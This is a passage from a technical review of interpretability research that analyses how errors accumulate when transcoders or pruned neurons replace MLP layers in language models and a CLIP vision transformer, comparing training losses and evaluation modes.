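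In the simplest experiment, each per-layer transcoder was trained with the other three MLPs left in place. The training loss was the KL divergence of the model's final predictions, not the usual reconstruction error. Replacing one MLP raised the loss by about 0.13 to 0.19, averaged over the four layers, while replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99.

Because the single-layer figure is an average over the layers, four times that figure is the sum of the four separate costs.

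| | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| One MLP replaced | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Sum of the four separate costs | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| All four replaced together | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Excess over the sum | 8% | 30% |

The last row assumes that the lower ends of both ranges come from the same $k$, and likewise the upper ends. The ranges cover transcoders with $k$ between 8 and 32, and transcoders with more active features are nearly always more accurate, so both lower ends probably belong to $k = 32$ and both upper ends to $k = 8$. Bushnaq and colleagues don't state this in their text. Because of rounding, the true excess at the lower end could be anywhere from 3% to 13%.

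On this reading, the cost of replacing all four is close to additive for the denser transcoders and clearly more than additive for the sparsest ones. To see what that suggests, it helps to know how the loss depends on the size of an error. For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the error's length, and the average cross-entropy increase behaves in much the same way if the original model is well calibrated. Four equal errors at right angles would therefore cost four times as much as one. Four errors pointing the same way would make an error four times as long and cost 16 times as much, which would be 2.1 to 3.0 nats. More generally, if the average cosine similarity between pairs of errors is $c$, the total is

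$$4 + 12c$$

times the cost of one. (The angles have to be measured by the errors' effect on the predictions.) The observed ratios, 4.3 and 5.2, correspond to average cosines of only about 0.03 and 0.10.

So a slight alignment between the errors would explain the whole excess, even if no transcoder handled altered inputs worse than the original MLP would have. The errors could also be at right angles, with the altered inputs causing the excess. In either case, the interaction between layers looks modest in this model. The excess is larger for the sparsest transcoders, which fits the earlier argument about thresholds, because larger errors switch more features on or off.

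The squared-error approximation is poor for loss increases near 1 nat. The loss increase from replacing a single layer also already includes any amplification of the error by the intact layers after it, so additive increases don't imply a gain of 1.

Near-additivity over four layers is also weak evidence about deeper models, because alignment that hardly matters with six pairs of layers can matter a lot with more pairs. Replacing 17 layers gives 136 pairs, and the total degradation would be $17 + 272c$ times that from one layer, where $c$ is the average cosine. That is about 25 times for an average cosine of 0.03 and about 44 times for 0.10.

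### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with the usual loss

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained PLTs and CLTs in the ordinary way, to reconstruct each MLP's output, and replaced all four MLPs with them. They plotted the loss increase against sparsity, along with the loss when every MLP output is set to zero. In discussing the plot, they report that their own method, described below, did better than both, but they don't rank PLTs against CLTs. Their discussion therefore doesn't show whether the CLT's advantage in the 18-layer model carries over.

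Any ranking of the methods would depend on how one counts active features, because L0 counts a CLT feature once no matter how many layers it writes to. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared the methods by active features per layer, active features per MLP output and active parameters.

They directly compare PLTs and CLTs in one respect, how reproducible the features are. They trained each kind of transcoder five times from different random starting points and, for each feature in one run, found the most similar feature in another. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for PLTs and 0.61 for CLTs. The difference suggests that a CLT has more freedom in how it divides up the same computation, though it has no direct bearing on accumulated error.

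### Training the whole replacement together

The usual loss does not penalise a transcoder for the harm its errors do later in the model. End-to-end training accounts for this harm by running the model with the transcoders in place and adjusting them to bring the final predictions closer to the original model's. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* introduced this method for sparse autoencoders. Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey worked on both that paper and the four-layer study.

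Bushnaq and colleagues trained some sets of transcoders end to end in error-propagating mode and others in clean-input mode, with KL divergence as the only reconstruction target. They then tested every set in every mode. The cross-entropy increases for PLTs were as follows.

| Training mode | Error-propagating test | Clean-input test |
|---|---|---|
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
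| Clean-input | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.18 at best |

When the training and test modes match, joint training helps a lot. The best error-propagating result falls from 0.56 with separately trained transcoders to 0.32 with jointly trained ones. In clean-input mode, replacing all four MLPs with jointly trained transcoders gives 0.18, hardly more than replacing a single MLP with a separately trained one.

Both results are below 0.52, the lowest sum of the separate increases. If the individual errors are as large as before, they must partly cancel. By the formula above, the average cosine between them would have to be about −0.13 for the increase of 0.32 and −0.22 for the increase of 0.18. Four errors of equal size cancel completely at −1/3, the lowest possible average cosine.

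When the modes don't match, the same transcoders increase the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 nats. The probability of the right token therefore falls, on a geometric average, to between 3% and 6% of its original value. CLTs showed the same pattern.

### Do the transcoders compensate for each other?

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that each jointly trained transcoder learns both to copy its own MLP and to correct for the systematic errors of the other transcoders. These corrections are right only for inputs like those it was trained on.

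For example, suppose the original first MLP writes 1 along some direction and the second writes nothing there. If only the sum affects the predictions, the first transcoder can write 3 and the second −2 without changing the loss.

Suppose these transcoders were trained in error-propagating mode. The second reads the 3 and learns to multiply it by −2/3. In a clean-input test, it reads the original model's 1 instead and writes −0.67, so the total is 2.33 instead of 1. If they had been trained in clean-input mode, the second would have learned to multiply the original 1 by −2. In an error-propagating test, it would then read 3 and write −6, for a total of −3. In both cases, neither transcoder resembles its MLP, but the loss in the training mode doesn't reveal this.

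The separately trained transcoders provide good evidence that joint training is responsible for most of the failure in error-propagating mode. Like the transcoders trained jointly in clean-input mode, they had never read an altered stream, and they used the same KL loss. Yet replacing all four MLPs with them raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99, compared with 2.9 to 3.5 for the jointly trained ones, so unfamiliar inputs alone probably don't explain most of the failure. The main difference is that each separately trained transcoder was trained alongside original MLPs, which couldn't adapt to its errors.

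It is weaker evidence that the transcoders are correcting errors in particular, because they could also have divided the work differently from the original MLPs. In clean-input mode, the last transcoder reads a stream that the first three original MLPs helped to compute, so it might produce much of the prediction while the earlier transcoders contribute little. The predictions would then also get worse when the last transcoder had to rely on the earlier transcoders' outputs. Comparing each transcoder's output with that of the MLP it replaced would show how much they differ, and checking how the differences at one layer relate to those at another would help to tell the two explanations apart. Either explanation would be a problem for someone who wants to use the transcoders to explain the original model.

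With the KL loss, the similarity between runs fell from 0.81 to 0.44 for PLTs and from 0.61 to 0.35 for CLTs. The PLTs in this comparison were trained one layer at a time, so the KL loss evidently allows many solutions even when transcoders are trained separately, and joint training adds more.

End-to-end training may also make features harder to read. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model a set of text examples, all but one of which activated the same feature, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Compared with the pieces found by the team's own method, features from transcoders trained with the usual loss were about as coherent, and features from transcoders trained end to end were less coherent. The 2024 paper on autoencoders had reported that end-to-end training did not reduce interpretability.

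A transcoder can respond to inherited error and still be faithful to the original model. In the quantised model that Chen and colleagues studied, the original blocks opposed much of the error they received, and a faithful transcoder should do the same. But it should also respond correctly when there is no error. Jointly trained transcoders don't, so their 0.32 can't count as a solution to accumulation, at least if the aim is to understand the original model. This failure wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted a sparse model that predicts text well and always ran it in the mode it was trained in.

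### Splitting the weights instead

Bushnaq and colleagues propose adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which splits each of the original weight matrices, including those in attention, into a sum of very simple matrices instead of training new layers to imitate the MLPs. A separate network predicts which of these simple matrices matter for each token. Training wholly or partly removes the others in many combinations, some chosen to do as much damage as possible, and penalises any change in the final predictions.

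The pieces that remain still pass through the MLP's original nonlinear function, so VPD uses part of the original computation instead of a substitute for it. Its cross-entropy increase was between 0.32 and 0.42 in all three modes. (With the same rule for selecting pieces but all the matrices decomposed, attention included, the paper gives a loss of 2.94, an increase of only 0.23, so the exact figure seems to depend on how one runs the test.)

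PLTs trained and tested in clean-input mode were more accurate than VPD, reaching 0.23 with 16 active features per layer against VPD's 0.42 or so. Bushnaq and colleagues describe VPD's lower accuracy in this mode as an expected tradeoff for faithfulness. That is plausible, since VPD's training removes so many different combinations of pieces that one piece can't rely on another's particular errors.

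Some of the stability may come from how the method selects pieces, which would make the result less impressive. The network that selects them reads the original model's activations from all layers at once. If it also does so in the error-propagating test, as the description of the method implies, inherited errors can't make it select the wrong pieces. They can make a transcoder's encoder select the wrong features, because it chooses them from the altered stream.

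The comparison also comes from people with a method to promote. Announcing the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". According to their listed settings, they trained VPD on about 13 billion tokens, 26 times as many as the transcoders, and used the same learning rate for every transcoder run. A longer or better-tuned transcoder run might have narrowed the gap under ordinary training. It seems less likely to have removed the large differences between modes, because more training with the same loss would reward the same cooperation between transcoders.

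They acknowledge several weaknesses of VPD, including that a stronger search can still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that ruin the model's predictions. A reader of the announcement also questioned whether a method built on pieces that matter for only a few tokens can capture circuits that are active on many.

### A short fine-tune with a mixed loss

The jointly trained transcoders in the four-layer study had no incentive to match the individual MLP outputs. A milder approach is to train with the usual reconstruction loss first and add KL divergence only at the end, without dropping the reconstruction term. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tested this on sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, and used the mixed loss for only the last 25 million tokens:

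$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

MSE is the squared reconstruction error, and the KL term measures how much the model's predictions change when the autoencoder is inserted. The factor $\alpha$ is recalculated for every batch to make the two terms equally large, because their raw sizes differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer.

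The fine-tune removed 20% to 50% of the cross-entropy increase that the autoencoders had caused. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features, but did worse with 20. A very small, rank-2 adjustment to the autoencoder's weights gave more than half the benefit. Karvonen infers that ordinary training leaves a simple error that is easy to correct.

When Karvonen fine-tuned with KL divergence alone, the loss on held-out text was practically the same as with the mixed objective, but the reconstruction error was much worse. Karvonen suggests that different sets of internal activations can lead to the same predictions. This fits the results from the four-layer model, where transcoders trained only on KL divergence could produce different activations at every layer at once and still lead to the same predictions.

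McDougall and colleagues used nearly the same method on a few of the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders and transcoders, with an extra setting $\beta$ for the weight of the KL term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}$$

Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives Karvonen's loss, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training.

Karvonen fine-tuned one autoencoder at a time. McDougall and colleagues don't describe replacing all the layers together during fine-tuning either, and they measure loss with a single autoencoder inserted. Karvonen expects the method to improve models with every MLP replaced, and says it might raise the 50% agreement in the 18-layer model, but did not test this.

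If the degradation from replacing each layer is roughly additive, as in the four-layer model, reducing it by 20% to 50% per layer should reduce the total by about as much, but the errors would still add up. Bushnaq and colleagues had already trained PLTs separately to minimise KL divergence, one layer at a time, and replacing all four MLPs with them still caused a degradation of at least 0.56.

The fully replaced GPT-2 in *The Circuits Research Landscape* is a closer test of mixed training on a whole replacement. Further training lowered its KL divergence but barely changed the average reconstruction error. The transcoders' outputs must therefore still be close to those of their MLPs, but the transcoders might have learned to make small errors that cancel each other. Running them in clean-input mode before and after the extra training would help show whether they did. If so, the improvement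 should shrink or disappear when each transcoder reads the original stream.

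## Gemma, Qwen and Llama: transcoders against pruned neurons

In the GPT-2 experiment, further training moved the fully replaced model closer to the original while the average reconstruction error hardly changed. In larger open models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a sharper mismatch between accuracy at each layer, which they call "reconstruction", and the accuracy of the whole model's predictions, which they call "replacement". Transcoders did worse on replacement than a method with no learned features, which keeps the model's most active neurons, sets the rest to zero and adds a small trained correction.

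### How the rival works

The MLPs in these models are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two readings of the input $x$:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}x, \qquad u_i = W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}x$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. Strong activations are positive about as often as they are negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two features, one per sign. Each layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and therefore 20,480 features, while the transcoders used for comparison have about 262,000 features per layer.

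For each token and layer, they keep the $k$ neurons with the largest $|a_i|$ and set the rest to zero, with $k$ between 32 and 128. The MLP's own output matrix turns the remaining activations into a pruned output $y$. They then add up to three corrections:

- a linear map, $\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$, which starts as the identity
- a skip term, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, which connects the layer's input directly to its output
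- a rank-one term for each neuron, which contributes only when that neuron is active and has separate vectors for positive and negative activations.

The linear map is fairly small, with 6.6 million weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B, about 8% as many as the MLP. Multiplying it into the MLP's output matrix leaves a pruned MLP whose neurons read the same directions as before but write somewhat different vectors.

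The training loss combines the normalised reconstruction error at each layer with the KL divergence from the original model, which is rescaled to match the reconstruction error, as in Karvonen's fine-tune. Training ran for 10,000 steps on 128-token sequences from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested both neurons and transcoders on 200 batches of FineWeb, leaving out the first two positions of each sequence.

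They define replacement as how well the model matches the original "when taken as a whole". This implies that they replace every MLP at once and let the errors propagate, although they never say so outright.

### Lower KL divergence, higher reconstruction error

On Gemma 3 4B, pruned neurons without any correction had high KL divergence and a normalised reconstruction error above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. Adding the linear map brought their KL divergence below that of the transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski report the same pattern across models.

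With the linear map alone, the neurons still had higher reconstruction error than the transcoders. Adding the skip and rank-one terms reduced this error but did not improve the KL divergence. It is unclear how much of the gap the extra terms closed. According to the main text, they closed some of it on Gemma 3 4B, but the appendix places the transcoders between the neurons with only the linear map and the neurons with a skip term. If so, neurons with a skip term would beat transcoders on both reconstruction error and KL divergence. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) found that adding a skip term to a transcoder also lowers its reconstruction error, so the fair comparison for neurons with a skip term would be a skip transcoder.

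The comparison across models appears only in plots, and Shabalin and Piotrowski give no top-token agreement for any model. They do state exact figures for seven sets of transcoders on Gemma 3 4B:

| Transcoders | Active features per token | Normalised reconstruction error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 64 | 0.166 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary TopK | 32 | 0.195 | 1.29 |
| Started from neuron directions | 32 | 0.209 | 1.16 |
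| Each feature tied to one neuron | 32 | 0.221 | 1.15 |
| Pulled towards groups of four neurons | 32 | 0.213 | 1.38 |
| Gemma Scope 2, sparser | about 47 | 0.156 | 4.59 |
| Gemma Scope 2, denser | about 154 | 0.106 | 1.23 |

The reconstruction errors come from layer 22. The caption gives that layer for the whole table, but the KL figures probably describe replacing every MLP layer. Replacing one layer out of 34 is unlikely to cause a divergence of 4.59, and the researchers mention training five transcoders on all layers of this model, which matches the number of their own transcoders in the table.

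If the figures are in nats, tokens sampled from the original model's predictions keep a geometric average of 46% of their probability in the best of these replaced models and 1% in the worst.

Going from 32 to 64 active features in the ordinary transcoders reduces the reconstruction error by 15% and the KL divergence by 40%. Between the two Gemma Scope sets, the reductions are 32% and 73%. For small errors, KL divergence is proportional to squared error, so the two should fall by similar percentages if the layers don't interact. The larger drop in KL divergence would be expected if inherited errors make later errors worse, though layer 22 may not be typical of the other 33 layers.

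In the middle rows, starting the features from neuron directions, or letting each one activate only when its own neuron is among the most active, made reconstruction worse but lowered the KL divergence. These transcoders had the same number of active features as the ordinary ones in the second row. However, the differences are small and might come from random variation between training runs.

### Why the two measures come apart

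Squared error counts every direction of a layer's output equally. The effect on the predictions depends on what later layers do with each direction. In the earlier notation, let $P^{\ell} = G^{L}\cdots G^{\ell+1}$ be the combined effect of the layers after $\ell$ on a small error. Then, approximately,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \sum_{\ell} P^{\ell} f^{\ell}$$

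where $f^{\ell}$ is the fresh error at layer $\ell$, and $H$ describes how strongly the predictions respond to each direction of the final stream. Ordinary transcoder training reduces each $\|f^{\ell}\|^2$ separately. It takes no account of $P^{\ell}$ and $H$, which determine how much an error matters, or of whether errors from different layers add or cancel.

Suppose an MLP's output has a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in another, and later layers depend only on the second.

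| | Squared error in the ignored direction | Squared error in the used direction | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.105 |
| Pruned neurons | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

The pruned neurons have nearly three times the transcoder's total reconstruction error, but only a sixth of its error in the direction the model uses. Training on squared error favors reconstructing the direction the model ignores, because that direction has nine times as much variance and so contributes more to the loss.

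Pruned neurons may also respond better than transcoders to error inherited from earlier layers. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP was only about 0.3. Shabalin and Piotrowski made the same comparison for six Gemma Scope transcoders and found that, in late layers, their similarity was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of uncorrected neurons with the same number of active units. This makes sense because the neurons that survive pruning keep their original input weights, so they react to an altered input much as they did before.

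A higher Jacobian similarity doesn't guarantee a lower KL divergence. The transcoders pulled towards groups of neurons had a slightly higher Jacobian similarity than the ordinary ones with 32 active features (0.232 against 0.225), but also a higher KL divergence. The skip term, unlike the few active units of a sparse layer, can respond to errors in every direction, yet adding it didn't lower the KL divergence. The sparse layer's lack of response in most directions may therefore not be what causes most of the remaining damage, or a single linear map for all tokens may be too crude to supply the right response.

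The replacement score, which comes from the local replacement model, would have been misleading. On 30 prompts, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons with 10 to 100 active units per token, but the sparser Gemma Scope set has by far the worst KL divergence in the table.

### An uneven contest

The correction for the pruned neurons was trained to lower KL divergence, but most of the transcoders were not trained for this. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned only a few of the Gemma Scope 2 models on KL divergence, and Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders on reconstruction losses. They evaluated the neurons and transcoders in the same way, but did not control for this difference in training by giving any transcoder the same correction or fine-tuning.

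A fairer test would attach the same linear map to the transcoders' outputs and train it on the same loss and text. This would probably help, since similar training helped Karvonen's autoencoders and the fully replaced GPT-2. But Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the transcoders' KL divergence as "substantially higher", so similar gains might only narrow the gap.

Training the linear map on reconstruction error alone would also help show whether the neurons' advantage comes from the map itself or from the KL term. The neurons have another, smaller advantage because their correction was trained on the same dataset used for the test, while the transcoders were trained on other text.

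Because the correction trains on the whole model's predictions, the maps at different layers could also learn to offset each other's errors, as the jointly trained transcoders in the four-layer model seem to have done. The reconstruction term discourages this but doesn't rule it out. One way to check is to put the original MLPs back at some of the layers. If the maps depend on each other, the predictions should get worse.

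*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* describes such a check on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Replacing only the first $k$ layers, the last $k$ layers or a single layer always gave a lower KL divergence than replacing all layers. Without the bridging loss, one part of the training objective, the error in the hidden states remained low but the KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially. A small squared error therefore doesn't guarantee that the replacement layers work well alongside the originals. Shabalin and Piotrowski report no such test for their corrected neurons.

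They conclude that neurons already capture what matters for replacement, and that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The first conclusion is fairly well supported, since the correction is small and, in its simplest version, only the original neurons read the layer's input. The best evidence for the second is the comparison between the neuron versions, which were all trained on the same loss and data. The extra terms improved reconstruction but not the predictions. This shows that such improvements are possible, but not how much of a transcoder's advantage in reconstruction is of this kind.

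Despite their lower KL divergence, the neurons were no easier to interpret than transcoder features. The two were about equal at their strongest activations, but neurons did worse when the examples covered the full range of activations. Transcoders were also much better at representing specific word pairs, such as "social security". For 1,500 such pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each pair in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. The text that most strongly activated the transcoder feature contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for the neuron.

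### Gemma 3's extra normalisation

Gemma 3 transcoders had higher KL divergence than Qwen and Llama transcoders with similar numbers of active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to a second normalisation step, which Gemma 3 applies to the MLP's output before adding it to the stream:

$$r^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + (1+w)\odot\frac{y^{\ell}}{\text{rms}(y^{\ell})}$$

Here rms is the root mean square of the vector's entries, $w$ is a learned vector and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The Gemma Scope transcoders predict the result after this step, so they replace the normalisation as well as the MLP.

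The researchers don't explain how this raises the KL divergence. One plausible way is that $w$ stretches some entries more than others, so a squared-error loss gives the most weight to errors in the stretched entries, even if later layers don't use them. At many layers, a few neurons or features aligned with $w$ dominated the Jacobian comparison until Shabalin and Piotrowski divided out the stretching.

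Second, the original model's normalisation corrects some errors inherited from earlier layers. If an error makes the MLP's raw output 20% too short, normalisation restores its length. A transcoder that also replaces the normalisation step passes the shortfall on to the next layer.

The table is consistent with this second explanation. The researchers' own transcoders appear to predict the output before normalisation, which would leave that step in place. With 64 active features, they reached a KL divergence of 0.77, compared with 1.23 for the Gemma Scope set with about 154. But the two sets also differ in training method and data, and the researchers trained their own transcoders on the same dataset that the test text came from. The reconstruction errors aren't directly comparable either, because the two sets have different targets.

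The extra normalisation step probably also explains why uncorrected neurons had a reconstruction error above 1. Suppose the pruned output has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the full output, and the discarded part is at right angles to what remains. Without normalisation, the squared error is $1 - c^2$ of the full output's squared length. Normalisation scales the pruned output up to the full output's length, which raises the error to $2 - 2c$ (ignoring $w$). If $c$ is 0.4, the error rises from 0.84 to 1.2.

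### Why neurons lost in 2025

Uncorrected neurons did worse than transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, as thresholded neurons had in the 18-layer model. The 2025 baseline had no trained correction and did not compensate for the average contribution of the neurons it set to zero.

The selection rule may also have worsened the neurons' results. Ameisen and colleagues used a fixed threshold, whereas keeping the top $k$ adapts to each layer. In Qwen 3, the activation needed to be among the top $k$ grows about tenfold from early to late layers, so a single threshold would keep too few neurons in early layers or too many in late ones. In a gated MLP, a positive threshold would also discard all strong negative activations.

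It is less clear how much the correction matters outside Gemma 3. Summarising all the models, Shabalin and Piotrowski write that transcoders had higher KL divergence than "any neuron variant", which taken literally includes uncorrected neurons. That claim can't be right for Gemma 3 4B, where neurons needed the correction to have lower KL divergence than transcoders. If it is right for Qwen and Llama, the neurons' advantage there can't come from training on KL divergence, because uncorrected neurons have no extra training.

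## Errors that spread between tokens and over repeated runs

The KL divergences that Shabalin and Piotrowski report for Gemma, Qwen and Llama are averages over many positions in a text. They don't separate errors that arose at a position from errors that came from earlier tokens. Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so errors can spread along a text only through it. When a model runs repeatedly on its own earlier output, as a language model does when it writes, errors can also pass from one run to the next.

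### Where attention looks and what it brings back

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$ from the stream. It also computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ at every position $j$ it can look at, which in a language model means position $i$ and all earlier ones. The match between query and key determines the weight of each position, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

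$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. If transcoders have altered the stream, the queries, keys and values all change. For small changes, the head's output changes by about

$$\Delta o_i \approx \sum_j p_{ij}\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta p_{ij}\,v_j$$

The first sum comes from altered values. The head attends to the right positions, but the content it copies from them is slightly wrong. The second sum comes from altered queries and keys, which shift the attention weights slightly, so the head mixes content from different positions in the wrong proportions.

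The effect of altered values is proportional to the error. The effect of altered queries and keys depends on how close the attention scores were to each other. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens, and an error raises one of the scores by 1. The weights change from 50% and 50% to 73% and 27%. If the weights had been 99% and 1%, raising the weaker token's score by 1 would only have changed them to 97% and 3%. Small errors therefore have little effect on a head that attends mostly to one token, although an error larger than the gap between the scores (about 4.6 here) would make it give more attention to the other token.

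In the fully replaced 18-layer model, errors can alter both the attention patterns and the values that attention moves between tokens, because Ameisen and colleagues let the attention layers run as usual. Their disturbance experiment froze the attention patterns, so it measured only the effect of altered values. Altered attention patterns may matter a lot for some tokens. In their graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer, and they suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends. An error at "National" could then harm the output without the graph showing it.

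Bushnaq and colleagues' three evaluation modes don't separate the two effects either. Running a fully replaced model twice, once with its own attention weights and once with the original model's, could separate them.

### When errors cancel

A head that spreads its attention over many positions averages their values, and this also averages the errors in them. Suppose the error at each position has a shared part of length $b$, identical everywhere, and an independent part of typical length $\sigma$. The squared length of the error in the head's average is then about

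$$b^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_j p_{ij}^2$$

The sum of a head's squared attention weights is 1 if the head attends to a single position and $1/n$ if it attends equally to $n$ positions. Suppose each position's error has length 1 and the part shared across positions has length 0.3, which is 9% of the squared error. After equal averaging over 100 positions, the error has length about 0.31, and the shared part makes up 91% of the squared error. If the errors were fully independent, the length would fall to 0.1.

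Averaging reduces the relative error only if the head collects information that the positions share, such as the language of the text. If the correct values are as unrelated as the errors, averaging shrinks both equally and the relative error stays the same. A head that retrieves information from a single token, such as a name to copy, doesn't average.

There are several reasons to expect positions to share errors. If the dictionary has no feature for the topic of a passage, the same component will be missing at every mention. Penalising the size of activations, as the 2024 loss does, tends to make a feature's activation too small wherever the feature occurs. Engels, Smith and Tegmark also predicted a sizeable part of their autoencoders' errors with a linear function of the input, which suggests that positions with similar inputs have similar errors. Spreading can also create shared errors,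 because later positions that attend to the same faulty token all receive the same error.

### Early and late positions

Errors at a token can come from earlier layers at its own position and at every position before it, so the replacement model may agree less with the original later in a text. But later positions can also average over more tokens, which may cancel some of the errors, and a longer context usually makes the original model more confident, so errors are less likely to change its top token. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

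No one seems to have published measurements of agreement by sequence position in a fully replaced language model. Ameisen and colleagues compare only the next-token prediction at the end of each short passage. Bushnaq and colleagues average over positions, as do Shabalin and Piotrowski, who leave out the first two without giving a reason. Measuring agreement by position would take hardly any extra computation, because a transformer already produces a prediction at every position.

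The first positions are worth treating separately. The first token can attend only to itself, so the original model has little basis for its prediction there, and the second has only one earlier token as context. In many language models, the first token's residual stream vector also has a much larger norm than the others, so it can dominate a squared error. Attention heads often put most of their weight on this token, called an attention sink, when there is no useful information to move from other tokens.

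Leaving these positions out of the score doesn't remove their influence on the model. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention weight to the first token, whose value is close to zero, and 10% to the rest of the text. An error in the first token's key lowers its attention score by 2. Its weight falls to 55% and the rest of the text gets 45%, so a head that should have written almost nothing writes 4.5 times as much. Every later position reads the same faulty key, so averaging can't remove the error.

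### Scoring a text and writing one

The language-model results so far come from scoring fixed text. A wrong prediction at one position has no effect on the next, because the replaced model takes its next input token from the passage. When a model generates text, it reads the tokens it has already produced, so one different token can change everything after it.

If each token matches the original model's choice independently with probability $p$, ten tokens in a row match with probability $p^{10}$, and the average number of matches before the first mismatch is $p/(1-p)$.

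| Match rate per token | Ten in a row | Average matches before the first mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 9 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 99 |

These numbers are only a rough guide, because matches aren't independent. Some passages are easier than others. If half of them had a match rate of 0.9 and half had a rate of 0.1, the average would still be 0.5, but ten tokens in a row would match in 17% of cases instead of 0.1%. Errors that many positions share would also make mismatches cluster in some passages, leaving longer runs of matches in others. Differences within a passage make long runs of matches less likely. If five tokens had a match rate of 0.9 and five had a rate of 0.1, all ten would match less than once in 100,000 attempts.

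If both models always output their most likely token, $p$ should be the match rate along the original model's own text. The 50% from the 18-layer model doesn't measure this, because that test left out the tokens on which the original was most confident, and the original's own text probably contains many of them.

KL divergence gives a more exact result, because it adds up over a text without any assumption of independence. Let $P$ be the original model's distribution over texts of $n$ tokens and $Q$ the replaced model's. Then

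$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\text{KL}\big(P(\cdot\,|\,x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\,|\,x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, written by the original model. The best transcoders for Gemma 3 4B in Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison had a KL divergence of 0.77. If that is in nats and also holds on text that Gemma itself writes (they measured it on web pages), the total for ten tokens is 7.7 nats. On a geometric average, the replaced model would then give the original's ten-token texts about 1/2,200 of the probability that the original gives them.

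Neither calculation measures the quality of the text the replaced model would write. If it writes "large" where the original would have written "big", the texts differ without either being wrong. If a difference shifts the later words by one position, counting matches at each position becomes meaningless, even if the rest of the text is the same. A more useful test would have the replaced model write a passage, then compare the probabilities both models assign to it. The original model's probabilities would show whether the passage is plausible. Comparing the gap between the models on this passage with their gap on human text would show whether they diverge more on the replaced model's writing.

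### Image patches and a summary token

The clearest evidence that errors spread through attention comes from image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos et al., 2026) studies two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, treats each patch as a token and adds a summary token. All tokens can attend to each other. To classify an image, CLIP compares a vector computed from the summary token's final state with vectors for the class names and picks the most similar.

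The patches affect the answer only if attention carries information from them to the summary token. The researchers replaced the MLPs from a chosen layer through the last with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), for only the summary token, only the patches or all tokens. They trained the transcoders on clean activations but let errors propagate in the test. The layers are numbered 0 to 11, and 128 features are active per token. The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy for ViT-B/32, the version that cuts an image into fewer, larger patches. CIFAR-100 is a set of photographs in 100 classes, on which the original model scores 61.65%.

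| First layer replaced | Summary token only | Patches only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.74% | 51.12% | 51.12% |
| 3 | 61.69% | 54.20% | 54.84% |
| 5 | 61.59% | 59.52% | 59.96% |
| 7 | 61.86% | 61.69% | 62.08% |
| 10 | 61.39% | 61.25% | 61.20% |
| 11 | 61.31% | 61.65% | 61.31% |

Replacing every patch MLP lowers accuracy by 10.5 percentage points, and also replacing the summary token's MLPs doesn't lower it further. Nearly all of the loss therefore reached the summary token through attention. The last row supports this. Replacing the patch MLPs in layer 11 doesn't change accuracy, because no attention layer follows that could carry the error to the summary token. The experiment doesn't show whether the harm came from altered values or from altered attention weights.

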